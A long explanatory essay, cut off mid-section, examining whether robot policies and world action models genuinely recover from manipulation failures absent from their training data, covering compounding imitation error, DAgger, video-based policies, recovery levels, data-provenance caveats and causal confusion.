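# Can learned models of the physical world let robots recover from failures they were never shown, and is it safe to rely on that near people?

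## How robots learn from demonstrations, and what counts as an unseen failure

Robot manipulation is the part of robotics concerned with machines that pick up, move and assemble things. Engineers used to program each movement by hand, but many research robots now learn from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a task done correctly, usually by a person steering the robot. Some of the newest also use a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next, often as video. Their developers report that these robots recover from slips and missed grasps without ever having had an example of how to do so. Both parts of this claim need defining, because "recover" can mean very different things and "without an example" depends on which examples are counted.

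Suppose a robot arm is meant to put a cup on a shelf, but its gripper closes just beside the cup and lifts nothing. One robot might carry on to the shelf and open its empty gripper there, while another might go back for the cup. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the first kind of behaviour in *LIBERO-Recover*, a simulated test of how robots cope with their own failures. An arm missed a black bowl and then kept moving its empty gripper towards the plate where the bowl belonged.

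### Copying, and why small errors grow

A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what it senses into its next movements. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the training data consists of many camera images, each paired with the action the person took at that moment. Training adjusts the policy until it gives the person's action a high probability for each image, but does not reward it for completing the task, such as putting a cup on a shelf.

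Researchers also usually assume that the demonstrations show successful behaviour, though not necessarily the best possible (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*). A cup-to-shelf dataset of that kind has many images of a gripper carrying a cup to the shelf, and perhaps none of a gripper travelling there empty. The closest match for an empty gripper is then one holding a cup, and the action recorded with that image is to keep moving to the shelf.

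Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift: the situations the robot meets differ from those in its training data. It feeds on itself, since a small error takes the robot somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the next error is likelier. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as it gets), and let *e* be the chance that the policy departs from the expert's action in a situation the expert would have reached. Over *T* steps,

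cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + *e* × *T*²

With *e* = 0.01 and *T* = 100, the last term is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, which is already the maximum total cost of a 100-step task. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out even the worst possible result for a policy that copies its teacher correctly 99 times in 100.

A simple example shows how the damage from mistakes can grow roughly with the square of a task's length. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from its first one. On average, it wastes about half a step in a ten-step task and about 37 steps in a hundred-step task. Making the task ten times as long wastes about seventy times as many steps because an early mistake spoils a longer remainder.

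One remedy is to let the learner make its mistakes during training. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method for this, called DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). The half-trained policy drives, and an expert labels every situation it gets into with the action the expert would have taken. Those labels are added to the dataset, and the policy trains again on all of it. After enough rounds, the extra cost is roughly *u* × *e* × *T*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For the same *e* and *T*, that comes to 1 instead of 100 if *u* = 1, or 5 if a mistake takes five steps to undo.

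The comparison is slightly too favorable to DAgger, because its *e* is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, where 1% is harder to achieve than on the expert's path. The size of *u* matters more. If the robot misses a cup and the cup stays upright, it loses a few steps. If it knocks the cup off the table and breaks it, it can lose the rest of the task, in which case *u* is about as large as *T* and the total error again grows with the square of *T*. DAgger is also laborious. In *WM-DAgger*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that DAgger's dependence on continuous human involvement keeps it from scaling.

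Researchers disagree somewhat about how literally to take the square. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) accepts that the 2010 bound is tight for the error measure that bound uses, but proves that plain copying can achieve linear growth under a different training penalty, the logarithmic loss. The proof's conditions include a deterministic expert that the policy can represent exactly, using the same parameters at every step. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the policy's shortfall relative to the total reward available did not grow with the length of the task. By contrast, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) addresses continuous control, the setting of most robot arms, where errors can compound exponentially when the system is unstable.

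This changes little for the missed cup. Foster and colleagues' guarantee keeps whole runs close to the expert's, which makes departures rare, but it doesn't cover what the policy will do after a departure.

### Two families of policy

Most of the large policies in the current debate belong to one of two families. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a model already trained on images and text, and trains further on robot demonstrations until it outputs movements. When the robot runs, the VLA takes in a camera image and an instruction and outputs actions, without first predicting what the scene will look like. In *mimic-video*, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues object that still images and text carry no information about how things move, deform or fall, so a VLA has to learn all of this from scarce robot recordings. Their own system belongs to the other family, so they have a stake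 in the comparison. A VLA can still learn some physics from demonstrations, but its training doesn't have to include predicting how the scene will change.

A world action model (WAM) predicts both future observations and actions, and is often built on a video generator. The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* describes a survey that sorts about a hundred papers into cascaded designs, which generate video first and then actions, and joint designs, in which one model produces both.

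In a cascaded WAM, the video generator takes the current image and an instruction and generates video frames showing how the next moments should look. For "put the cup on the shelf", the frames would show fingers around the cup, then the cup rising, then the cup over the shelf. An inverse dynamics model infers which robot action leads from each frame to the next. The robot carries out those actions, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle starts again.

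The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes a practical advantage of this split. The video generator can train on enormous collections of ordinary footage, and only the inverse dynamics model needs robot recordings with the actions attached. Predicting the actions also seems to be easier than predicting the video. When Pai and colleagues gave their action component features from the real future video instead of predicted ones, its success rate was nearly perfect. However, errors in the predicted frames carry over into the robot's movements. If the generated video shows a cup rising between the fingers, the inverse dynamics model will return the movements for lifting a cup, even if the gripper is empty.

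A joint WAM is a single model trained on future images and actions together. In many versions, both start as random noise, and the network refines them together over several passes into a short video clip and a matching set of movements. In older work, the world model and the policy were trained separately, so prediction errors never altered the policy. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) points out that in a joint model, these errors adjust the same network that produces the movements.

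*Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, describes LingBot-VA, a system that arranges video and actions in one long sequence, with four actions to each compressed video frame. It predicts the next few frames, infers the actions that fit them, and has the robot carry those actions out. The real camera images then replace the predicted ones in its memory. So if the system predicted that the cup would rise but the gripper came up empty, the next prediction starts from an empty gripper. This doesn't guarantee that the next prediction will show the arm going back for the cup, and most of the disagreement about these systems is over whether it will.

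Papers differ on how to separate cascaded models from joint ones. LingBot-VA predicts frames and then infers its actions from them by inverse dynamics, as cascaded models do, but *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) classifies it as a joint model because one shared architecture does both. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) instead distinguishes models that predict states and actions together from models that infer actions from predicted states.

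WAMs in both schemes also differ in whether they predict the future while the robot is moving, and this difference matters more for recovery. Some do, including LingBot-VA and DreamZero. Fast-WAM predicts video only during training. Pai and colleagues' system is in between because it uses the video model's internal features but by default doesn't generate a complete picture. If a robot using a model like Fast-WAM goes back for the cup, it does so without first generating a video of the failure.

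### Action chunks

Policies in both families usually output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before planning again from a new observation. According to Lazzati and colleagues, nearly every large robot policy since an influential system called ACT works this way.

While a robot carries out a chunk of actions, it is acting on an old image. The policies in *LIBERO-Recover* output eight actions per chunk and run at twenty actions per second, so they use a new image every 0.4 seconds. With the 32-action chunks that Liu and colleagues also tried, the gap is 1.6 seconds. If the robot's fingers miss an object on the second of eight actions, it still carries out the other six. Slow prediction can add to the delay. The Decoder reports that DreamZero makes about seven predictions a second, compared with around fifty for a traditional robot controller.

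Engineers accept this because chunking raises success rates. On a set of 90 simulated tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found that the person's action was easiest to predict from the image ten steps earlier, which suggests that human demonstrators respond with a lag. On those tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from a deliberately outdated image did as well as one that used chunks. In other settings the lag explained only part of the benefit, and the researchers attribute the rest to an effect like averaging over several slightly different policies. These results concern finishing ordinary tasks, though, and a method that helps a robot reproduce a smooth human motion may well be the wrong one for the half second after a missed grasp.

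### Four levels of recovery

A robot recovers from a failure when it reaches its original goal through actions suited to the state the failure left behind. Liu and colleagues define a failure state as one that the robot's own action caused, and from which carrying on would not reach the goal but some other sequence of actions still could. If the task is to put a cup on a shelf, missing the cup leads to a failure state, but breaking it does not, because no sequence of actions could then put it on the shelf in one piece. The recovery rate is the share of failures after which the robot still completes the task without help.

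They sort failures into four levels by the least that the robot has to do about them.

| Level | What the failure changed | Example in *LIBERO-Recover* | The missed cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Retry | Next to nothing | Grasping again at an object that has not moved | The cup stands where it stood |
| 2. Adapted action | The object's position or angle, though the robot can still use it as it is | A moka pot lies on its side and needs a grasp from a new direction | The cup has slid and turned, so the old approach no longer fits |
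| 3. Restoring the object | The object itself, so that the task cannot go on yet | A failed grasp has displaced a bowl, and the robot must recover its position first | The cup has tipped over and must stand upright before it can go on the shelf |
| 4. Clearing the environment | Something other than the target | A bowl blocks the way to a wine bottle | The gripper has dragged a box in front of the cup |

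Assigning a failure to a level can take judgement. A pot on its side belongs to level 2 if the robot can pick it up lying down, and to level 3 if it has to right the pot first. Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model propose a level for each failure, and four people experienced in steering robots checked the proposals. The arm's position also matters, because some failures leave it twisted or near the edge of its reach. In a few cases, the people who recorded recoveries moved the arm back to a more workable position before touching the object.

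Success at level 1 is somewhat weak evidence that a policy responds to failure, because a retry (repeating the failed action, with or without changes) is enough to succeed. A policy that responds to the failure and one that repeats grasps regardless of the outcome will both end up with the cup. From level 2 upwards, blind repetition should mostly fail, so success there is stronger evidence.

### Three meanings of "never shown"

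An unseen failure is one whose correction appears nowhere in the training data under discussion. It matters which data is meant, because a modern robot policy has several layers of training data, and a claim that nobody showed it how to regrasp can refer to any of them.

In the narrowest sense, a failure is unseen if the task's own demonstrations don't show how to correct it. For example, a person steers a robot through fifty recorded runs of moving a cup to a shelf without ever missing a grasp, and the robot later misses one and goes back for the cup. A team can check that the correction is absent only by watching the recordings, because a demonstration counts as successful if the cup ends up on the shelf, even if the person fumbled, reopened the gripper and tried again.

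In a stronger sense, a failure is unseen only if it appears nowhere in the robot data that the model trained on. Before training on the fifty cup runs, a large policy has typically trained on robot recordings pooled from many laboratories, across many tasks and machines. Those recordings very probably include a gripper missing a block or a spoon and trying again. If so, the policy already had an example of regrasping and applied it to a new object, the cup. That is useful, but a smaller achievement than working out the correction from an understanding of physics.

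Under the strictest definition, a failure is unseen only if it is also absent from any human video used in training. This is hardest to establish for WAMs, the models this argument is about. A VLA's original training consists largely of still images and text, but WAMs can learn from footage with no robot in it, and people in ordinary footage often drop things and pick them up again. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that one such model, GR-2, was trained on 38 million video clips. Checking them for a particular failure at one clip per second, day and night, would take about 440 days. Many robotics teams could not run that check even in principle, because they start from video generators that others trained. For example, Pai and colleagues use Cosmos-Predict2, and LingBot-VA builds on Wan2.2.

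A video of a hand going back for a mug holds no motor commands, so one can fairly object that it is not a demonstration for a robot. This is why the two stronger meanings should be kept separate. The video still shows what comes next after a miss, and that is all a cascaded WAM needs from its video generator, because the inverse dynamics model supplies the movements.

Most claims that a robot recovered from a failure it was never shown therefore establish only the first meaning, that the failure was absent from the task's own demonstrations. Those demonstrations are usually the only layer of training data that the developers recorded themselves and that is small enough to inspect. The other two layers contain millions of recordings, and nobody has searched them to confirm that the failure is absent. Even in *LIBERO-Recover*, a fairly controlled case, this is only partly resolved. Liu and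 colleagues trained all six policies on the same 6,193 simulated demonstrations, so the robot actions the policies learned from in that training are known, but the underlying image, text and video models had already been trained on other data.

How much this matters depends on the question. The first meaning is enough for a warehouse operator who has recorded fifty demonstrations and wants to know whether the robot will cope with a miss that is not among them. To claim that the robot worked out the correction by predicting the physical world, one needs at least the second meaning, or the third if the model was trained on internet video.

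## The case that learning to predict the world produces real recovery

If every demonstration shows a gripper carrying the cup to the shelf, a policy that copies demonstrations has little to guide it when the gripper fails to grasp the cup. The case for world action models is that they can handle this better. A video model has trained on far more footage than any set of demonstrations contains, and what it has learned about how hands, cups and tables move still applies when the gripper is empty. It can generate a plausible way to finish the task from any starting image. On this view, a robot needs no examples of recovery, because recovering is just doing the task from an unusual starting point.

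*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) develops the underlying idea in the most detail. It describes DreamZero, a policy with 14 billion parameters built on a video generator. The paper's claims are about unfamiliar tasks and places, but extending them to recovery is natural because the demonstrations may not have covered how the table looks after a missed grasp.

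### From an empty gripper back to the cup

Ye and colleagues divide the policy's job into two factors, which a single network learns together:

*p*(next images and actions) = *p*(next images, given past images, instruction and joint positions) × *p*(actions, given past and next images and joint positions)

The instruction to put the cup on the shelf appears only in the first factor, so the predicted video determines whether the robot goes back for the cup. The second factor supplies the movements that match the video.

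Suppose a robot tries to grip a cup and misses. DreamZero takes the camera images, which show the cup still on the table, and generates the next 1.6 seconds of video together with 48 movements. If the mechanism works, the video shows the gripper opening, coming down around the cup and closing again. Real camera images then replace the predicted ones, as in LingBot-VA, so after a second miss the cycle could repeat until the robot grips the cup.

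Recovery depends on the robot using new images often enough. A naive version of DreamZero needed about 5.7 seconds of computing for each 1.6-second chunk of movement. Ye and colleagues cut this to about 0.15 seconds, and they let the arm continue with its latest chunk while the network processes newer images, so a correction can arrive before the chunk ends. The fastest version performed somewhat worse, completing 74% of a table-clearing task on average, compared with 83% for a version that took 0.35 seconds. The network also keeps up to 6.6 seconds of past images, so a failed grasp can stay in its input for a few seconds.

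The argument is strongest on the second factor. To go back for a cup, an arm has to move a few centimetres sideways, lower itself and close its gripper. Almost any robot recording contains these movements. 1X (2026), which makes a humanoid home robot called NEO, trained its inverse dynamics model on 400 hours of robot data that included random play and motions with no task. A model trained this way can infer how to move a hand from its position in one image to its position in the next, even if its data contains no recoveries.

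DreamZero's success depends almost entirely on the video it generates. Ye and colleagues traced most of its failures to errors in that video, and report that the policy "faithfully executes whatever trajectory the video predicts". They find this encouraging, because a better video generator should then make a better robot. A comparison of model sizes gives them some support. On easy pick-and-place tasks, a 14-billion-parameter version completed 50% of the work and a 5-billion-parameter version completed 21%, and the smaller one more often generated things that weren't there.

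### Why footage of people might supply what is missing

A video generator must have learned from its training data that an empty hand beside a cup usually goes back to the cup. Robot demonstrations teach little of this if the operators discard their clumsy runs, but ordinary footage of people mostly hasn't been filtered this way. For example, it might show someone clearing a table who knocks a mug and reaches after it as it slides. Ye and colleagues point out that video-based models learn from every pair of consecutive frames, so each moment of that correction would be a training example, even if the clip is labeled only "clearing the table".

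This seems plausible, but nobody has measured it in the systems discussed in this section. Neither 1X nor Ye and colleagues report how many fumbles their footage contains, or compare a model trained on footage with fumbles to one trained on footage without them.

Ye and colleagues have evidence for a weaker claim, that a robot can gain skills from video that contains no robot action data. They recorded 12 minutes of people doing nine tasks that were missing from DreamZero's robot data. They then trained DreamZero further on its original data mixed with this footage, which they used only for image prediction. Average progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. Using 20 minutes of video from a different robot instead raised it to 55.4%. The standard errors are between 7 and 11 points, so if the two sets of runs are independent, the 16-point gain from human video is only a little over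 one standard error of the difference. The recordings showed people carrying out the tasks, so the experiment leaves open whether a robot can also learn corrections from video.

1X relies even more heavily on human footage. It trained a 14-billion-parameter video generator on 900 hours of first-person human video, then adapted it to its NEO robot with 70 hours of robot data, almost all of it picking and placing. The robot then attempted two-handed tasks and interactions with people, neither of which appeared in the robot data. When 1X left out the human video, reviewers accepted fewer of the model's generated clips for new tasks but no fewer for familiar ones. On dish scrubbing, the hardest real-world comparison, only the version trained with both human video and detailed captions ever succeeded.

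### What the video-based policies have shown

DreamZero's results on new tasks are the best measured in this group. On a two-armed robot, it averaged 39.5% progress on ten tasks absent from its robot training data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces. The best VLA in the comparison averaged 16.3%, although its developers had already trained it on thousands of hours of other robot data. On a single-arm robot, DreamZero completed 9 of 40 attempts at unseen tasks, and the two VLAs completed 5 and 3. VLAs that Ye and colleagues trained on DreamZero's robot data, without the earlier robot training, made almost no progress.

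These numbers support the idea that video prediction helps a robot in situations its demonstrations didn't cover, but they are much weaker evidence that it helps the robot recover from failures. The 39.5% progress score combines attempts that went smoothly with attempts in which the robot slipped and tried again, and Ye and colleagues don't separate the two in their main results. To do so, they would have to count the attempts with a failed grasp and how many of those still reached the goal.

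1X tested its system 30 times on each task, but the test setup gave the robot little chance to recover from mistakes. Generating five seconds of video takes 11 seconds, and extracting the actions takes another second. NEO then carries out the whole five-second motion before the model uses a new image, so it can't correct a miss partway through. 1X lists replanning from new images, partly for recovery, among the things it still has to build.

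One of 1X's experiments helps the case. To have NEO pull a tissue from a box, the company generated eight videos instead of one and had the robot act on the best. Success rose from 30% to 45%. Acting on a visibly wrong video, such as one showing NEO picking up the whole box, almost never worked. So at least in this task, the quality of the prediction affected the robot's success, as the proposed mechanism requires.

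Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) uses prediction more sparingly. The policy is a VLA, but a small world model can give it an image of how the scene should look at the end of the current step. For the missed cup, another component would output the step "pick up the cup", the world model would generate an image of the cup in the gripper, and the VLA would output movements to bring the scene closer to that image. An empty gripper doesn't match the image, so the image would keep guiding the robot back to the cup. That guidance would be lost if the component that outputs the steps moved on to "put the cup on the shelf" too early.

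Physical Intelligence gives no recovery figures for π0.7. Its closest example is a robot asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task the company had collected no demonstrations of. After a few false starts, the robot completed only part of the task, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company also trained π0.7 on recordings of robots working on their own, including poor attempts labelled as poor. Some of those recordings probably show missed grasps and what the robot did next. If so, a regrasp by π0.7 would be new only in its details.

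Physical Intelligence tried to find out where the air fryer skill came from. After a long search, the team found two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some material in a public dataset. Searching the same data for a gripper that slid off something and went back would be much harder, because an air fryer has a name that may appear in a label.

### Recoveries from systems that were not built to predict video

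The most striking description of recovery comes from Generalist, a robotics company that announced a model called GEN-1 in April 2026. In one task, a robot sorts car parts into kits, and a washer sometimes gets knocked out of place in its gripper. Generalist reports that the robot may then set the washer down and grasp it again, push it partway into its slot and use the slot to help adjust the grip, or bring in its other hand. The company describes this behaviour as "well outside the training distribution".

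This is more impressive than repeating a failed grasp, because the washer now sits differently in the gripper and the original movement no longer fits. The robot has three ways of dealing with that, so it is unlikely to be replaying one fixed routine. This is at least level 2 of the four levels of recovery, an adapted action.

The cause of these corrections is harder to establish. Generalist trained the base model on data from wearable devices worn by people doing everyday activities, with no robot data, and its dataset has grown to more than half a million hours. It then used about one hour of robot data for each of the tasks it reports, along with human guidance and reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves through its own attempts. People handling small parts adjust their grip constantly, and a robot that practises with washers will drop some, so either the wearable data or the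 robot's practice could have included something close to these corrections. They may well have been "outside the training distribution" of the hour of robot demonstrations, but the company's account doesn't establish that for the rest of the training data.

Generalist describes GEN-1 as a large model that outputs actions in real time, not as one that predicts video. GEN-1 is therefore evidence that training on a very large amount of human physical experience can produce varied recoveries. It supports the claim about prediction only if that training gave the model some internal ability to predict. Generalist itself notes that actions nobody trained the model to take can be a liability as well as a benefit.

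The company reports average success of 99% on a set of tasks, compared with 64% for its previous model, and a run of more than 200 boxes folded without help. It doesn't publish a recovery rate. A robot could complete a run like that by rescuing dozens of bad folds or by hardly ever making one, and only a count of the bad folds would show which happened.

A much less capable robot shows something similar. In *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, an engineering student at the University of Toronto describes six weeks of work on an entry for the BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge, a Stanford competition in household tasks. After training on 22 tasks, the student's robot would back away from a failed grasp, turn and try again. When it hit a door frame, it changed its angle of approach. The student reports that these behaviours "weren't present in any training demonstration".

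If that is right, it is a stronger claim than most developers make about their data, because it covers all of the team's demonstrations. But the post doesn't explain how anyone checked thousands of recordings, and the student noticed the retries while watching test runs and didn't count them. The entry's final score was 1.78%, so the retries can't have rescued many tasks. The policy was also a VLA that wasn't required to predict future images. The example therefore supports the broader claim that recovery can appear without examples, but somewhat weakens the narrower claim that prediction produces it.

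### The theorem that capable agents contain a predictive model

Someone who holds the narrower claim could reply that a VLA may have learned to predict anyway. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supports this reply. It proves that any agent competent enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its surroundings, however its designers trained it.

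The agents pursue goals made of several steps in order, such as reaching the cup, then holding it, then standing at the shelf. Some goals can be met by completing either of two sequences. An agent is competent if, for every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − *d* times the best chance any agent could have. If *d* = 0.1, its chance of success is at least 90% of the best possible.

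The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Imagine that a robot can earn success in one of two ways: by having at most three of its next ten grasps hold, or by having at least four hold. A competent robot will pursue whichever is likelier. If an observer moves the dividing line up or down and watches where the robot's choice flips, the flip reveals roughly how often its grasps hold. Richens and colleagues show that the same can be done for every action in every state. If *p* is the true probability that an action has a given result, the recovered estimate satisfies

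error ≤ √[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) ]

The error in the model extracted from an agent shrinks as the agent handles longer goals or comes closer to the best possible performance. In a small test with 20 states and five actions, the researchers extracted fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

The theorem's guarantee is too loose to ensure that an agent has learned about rare events, which is a problem for recovery. For an agent with *d* = 0.1 and *n* = 50, the estimated probability of a result with even odds is within about 11 percentage points of the true value. For a grasp that slips once in a hundred times, the margin is about 2 points either way, so the estimate could be zero. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence even if its policy contains no information about the slip. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that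 an imperfect agent need not learn low-probability events, and a good robot's failures are low-probability events.

The theorem also assumes a finite world with fixed rules, in which the agent observes everything and can get from any state to any other. This rules out permanent damage, so the theorem can cover a robot that misses a cup but not one that shatters it. The assumption of full observation looks less serious now that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) has extended the result to partial observation. The paper also shows that agents competent at a narrower range of goals still contain a model.

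A more basic difficulty is that the case for recovery must show that having a model makes an agent competent. Richens and colleagues prove the converse, that a competent agent's policy contains a model. The competence they assume already includes coping with mishaps, because an agent that gave up after every slip would fall short of the best possible success rate. They also state that they prove only that the model exists, and do not claim that the agent plans with it. The theorem offers little help with the student's robot, because a policy that scores 1.78% is nowhere near competent across many long goals.

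### Learning from the attempt that failed

After a failure, a robot has new information about how the attempt turned out. In *Counterfactual World Models*, Balestriero, Varaku and LeCun (2026) study how a world model could use this information to infer what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

Their main example is a boat in a current that nobody can see. An ordinary world model predicts where the boat will end up on average over all the currents it might meet. Suppose that for a northward heading it predicts a position 10 metres north, and the boat actually ends up 10 metres north and 3 metres east. The extra 3 metres are the effect of the current on this occasion. To estimate where the boat would have gone on a westward heading, take the model's prediction for that heading, 10 metres west, and add the same 3 metres east. The answer is 7 metres west. In general,

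estimated outcome of the other action = what actually happened + prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken

The correction needs no new training, just two predictions and some arithmetic, but it does rely on an assumption about physics. The researchers prove that no amount of ordinary training data can replace this assumption, because the data never shows two different actions under the same current. In one river, a current that carries northbound boats far downstream might do the same to westbound boats, while in another, the currents that are worst for northbound boats might be the mildest for westbound ones. With the right mix of currents, the records from both rivers would look identical, because each trip shows only one heading. A model could fit those records perfectly and still be wrong about what would have happened on the other heading. The survey *World Models*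 (2026) adds that in practice, when the imagined action is far from anything in the data, a predicted sequence can be coherent and yet wrong about cause and effect.

The assumption is that the action and the disturbance push on the boat separately. Over a short step, each then has an effect roughly proportional to the step's length, and their influence on each other grows only with the square of that length. If the step is short enough, their combined effect is close to the sum of the two. Halving the step cuts the share of the disturbance's effect that the correction gets wrong (measured as squared error) to about a quarter.

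In simulation, this correction made a large difference. Balestriero and colleagues let a planner observe one attempt and then choose the action that would have reached a goal under the same disturbance. It succeeded in 35–69% of cases, depending on the task and the image encoder. A planner that had the exact simulator but did not see the outcome of the attempt succeeded in 14–23%. With two more tries, the corrected model reached 51–97%, while the same model without the correction stayed at 9–24%.

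A missed grasp caused by a lasting fault fits this well. If a badly calibrated arm always lands a centimetre to the left, the robot can learn the error from its first miss and allow for it on the next attempt. The researchers tested this kind of fault over three consecutive movements, and success rose from 4–25% to 11–51%. When the disturbance changed at random before each movement, the correction made almost no difference on average, and with no disturbance it made results somewhat worse. A robot would therefore have to judge whether the cause of a miss will persist.

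The retries in these experiments are also easier than a real robot's, which have to start from wherever the last attempt left things. The simulator puts everything back where it was before the attempt and replays the same disturbance, so a cup that the gripper had knocked over would be upright again. At best this corresponds to level 1, where the failure changed almost nothing.

Contact causes further trouble because it breaks the assumption that small changes have small effects. A shift of a few millimetres can determine whether a finger misses the cup or sends it sliding. Balestriero and colleagues simulated a tool pushing a block, though not grasping. When a push might or might not touch the block, the corrected estimates of the block's speed were worse than estimates that ignored the outcome. This happened even when the researchers used exact averages from the simulator in place of a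 learned model, so a better world model would not have fixed it. The correction also failed on raw pixels, and they conclude that a model that predicts pixels would first need to extract compact quantities such as positions.

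## Other explanations for a successful regrasp, and tests that tell them apart

A robot that goes back for a missed cup may not have learned anything about how cups behave. It may be starting the task again because the table looks as it did at the beginning. The training data may include someone fumbling a cup and picking it up again. The robot may try so often that one attempt is bound to succeed, or it may have trained on so many scenes that a missed grasp is hardly unfamiliar. All four explanations can hold for the same robot, and a video of the regrasp fits each of them. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the cup, the training data or the model.

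### Starting again from a familiar scene

After a clean miss, the cup is still where it was, so a policy that acts only on the current image receives nearly the same picture as at the start of the task. The demonstrations all show the robot reaching for the cup from there, so it reaches again. The policy may have no record of the first try, even though an onlooker thinks the robot noticed a mistake and corrected it.

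A robot could also try a grasp again because it has no memory of the failed attempt. The BEHAVIOR-1K entrant's robot planned again about every 0.3 seconds from the current view. According to *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, it might be halfway through a doorway, treat the door as closed and try to open it again. This causes a collision in a doorway, but after a missed grasp the same lack of memory would lead the robot to reach for the cup again, which would look like persistence.

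An experimenter can expose this by moving the cup so that starting again fails. Sliding it a few centimetres is the weakest test, because the cup's starting position usually varies slightly between demonstrations anyway. Tipping it over is a better test, since few demonstrations begin with a cup on its side. Wedging it behind a box is the strongest of the three, because the robot then has to do something that no ordinary run requires, such as pulling the cup clear first.

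Some of the failures that Liu and colleagues recorded look like policies starting again when they shouldn't. A juice carton and a moka pot had fallen on their sides, and the policy kept approaching them with grasps suited to their upright positions. In another case, a bowl stood in front of some cream cheese, and the policy repeatedly hit the bowl while reaching for the cheese instead of moving the bowl aside. The policy failed in these ways even though it had trained on recorded recoveries.

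Defenders can answer that starting again is harder than it sounds, because after a miss the arm is low over the table with its gripper closed, while the ordinary demonstrations start with an open one. Liu and colleagues consider this difference important enough to begin half of their trials with a closed gripper. Many policies never start again, like the one that carried an empty gripper to the plate. A clean regrasp is therefore some evidence that the robot's movements depend on where the cup is, but it isn't evidence of anything deeper. Only cases like GEN-1's handling of a shifted washer seem to provide that.

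### Following the arm instead of the cup

Causal confusion is one likely reason a policy would carry an empty gripper to the plate when its camera shows the bowl still on the table. A causally confused policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A driving policy learns from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the policy doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A second policy, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, drives well.

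To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues gave policies for several simple control tasks and video games the expert's previous action as an extra input. With or without it, the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. When the policies took control, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the extra input improved the predictions but lowered the score.

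De Haan and colleagues also cite earlier results from a driving simulator, where a policy that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not. When it drove the car, however, it went about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern of low error on recordings and poor performance in use. A developer who checks a policy only against recorded demonstrations will therefore miss the problem.

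The previous action is an especially common false cue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. People move smoothly, so repeating the last movement is usually a good guess at the next one. The student who entered BEHAVIOR-1K ran into a version of this problem. The student's policy received the robot's joint positions and learned to "continue the current trajectory". Its error on held-back data was very low, but the robot mostly jittered in place because the policy hadn't learned how to start a movement. The student fixed this by hiding the joint positions during part of the training, 60% of the time at first.

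The same shortcut could explain why a robot carries on with an empty gripper. When the fingers close beside a cup, the arm's joint positions are nearly the same as after a successful grasp, and in the demonstrations the arm always moved up and towards the shelf next. A policy that relies on joint positions will do the same, while one that relies on the image will go back, because the image shows a cup on the table. Hiding the joint positions during training could make the policy rely on the image instead, and the robot would then start to regrasp without having learned anything new about cups. The student credits the robot's retries to varied data and to the removal of obstacles like this shortcut, but didn't test either separately.

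Developers therefore face a trade-off in giving a policy memory. The policy needs some record of a failed try to learn from it, but that record usually also reveals the policy's own recent movements, which can lead the robot to continue as if the try had not failed.

De Haan and colleagues remedy this by intervening on the inputs. If someone switched the brake light on by hand and the expert didn't brake, the light could not be what makes the expert brake. They train one policy that can run on any subset of its inputs, then use trial runs or an expert's answers to find the subset that works. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets of *n* inputs, or 1,024 for ten, so they fit a simple model to the results instead of trying every subset. A rough check for the missed cup takes much less work. An experimenter can feed the policy an image of the cup on the table together with joint positions from a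 successful lift. If the policy outputs the movement towards the shelf, it is relying on the joint positions rather than the image.

### Corrections that were already in the data

The second explanation is that the robot learned to regrasp from examples nobody noticed in robot recordings, human video or its own practice during later reinforcement learning. It is less obvious that a robot could learn a correction from human video.

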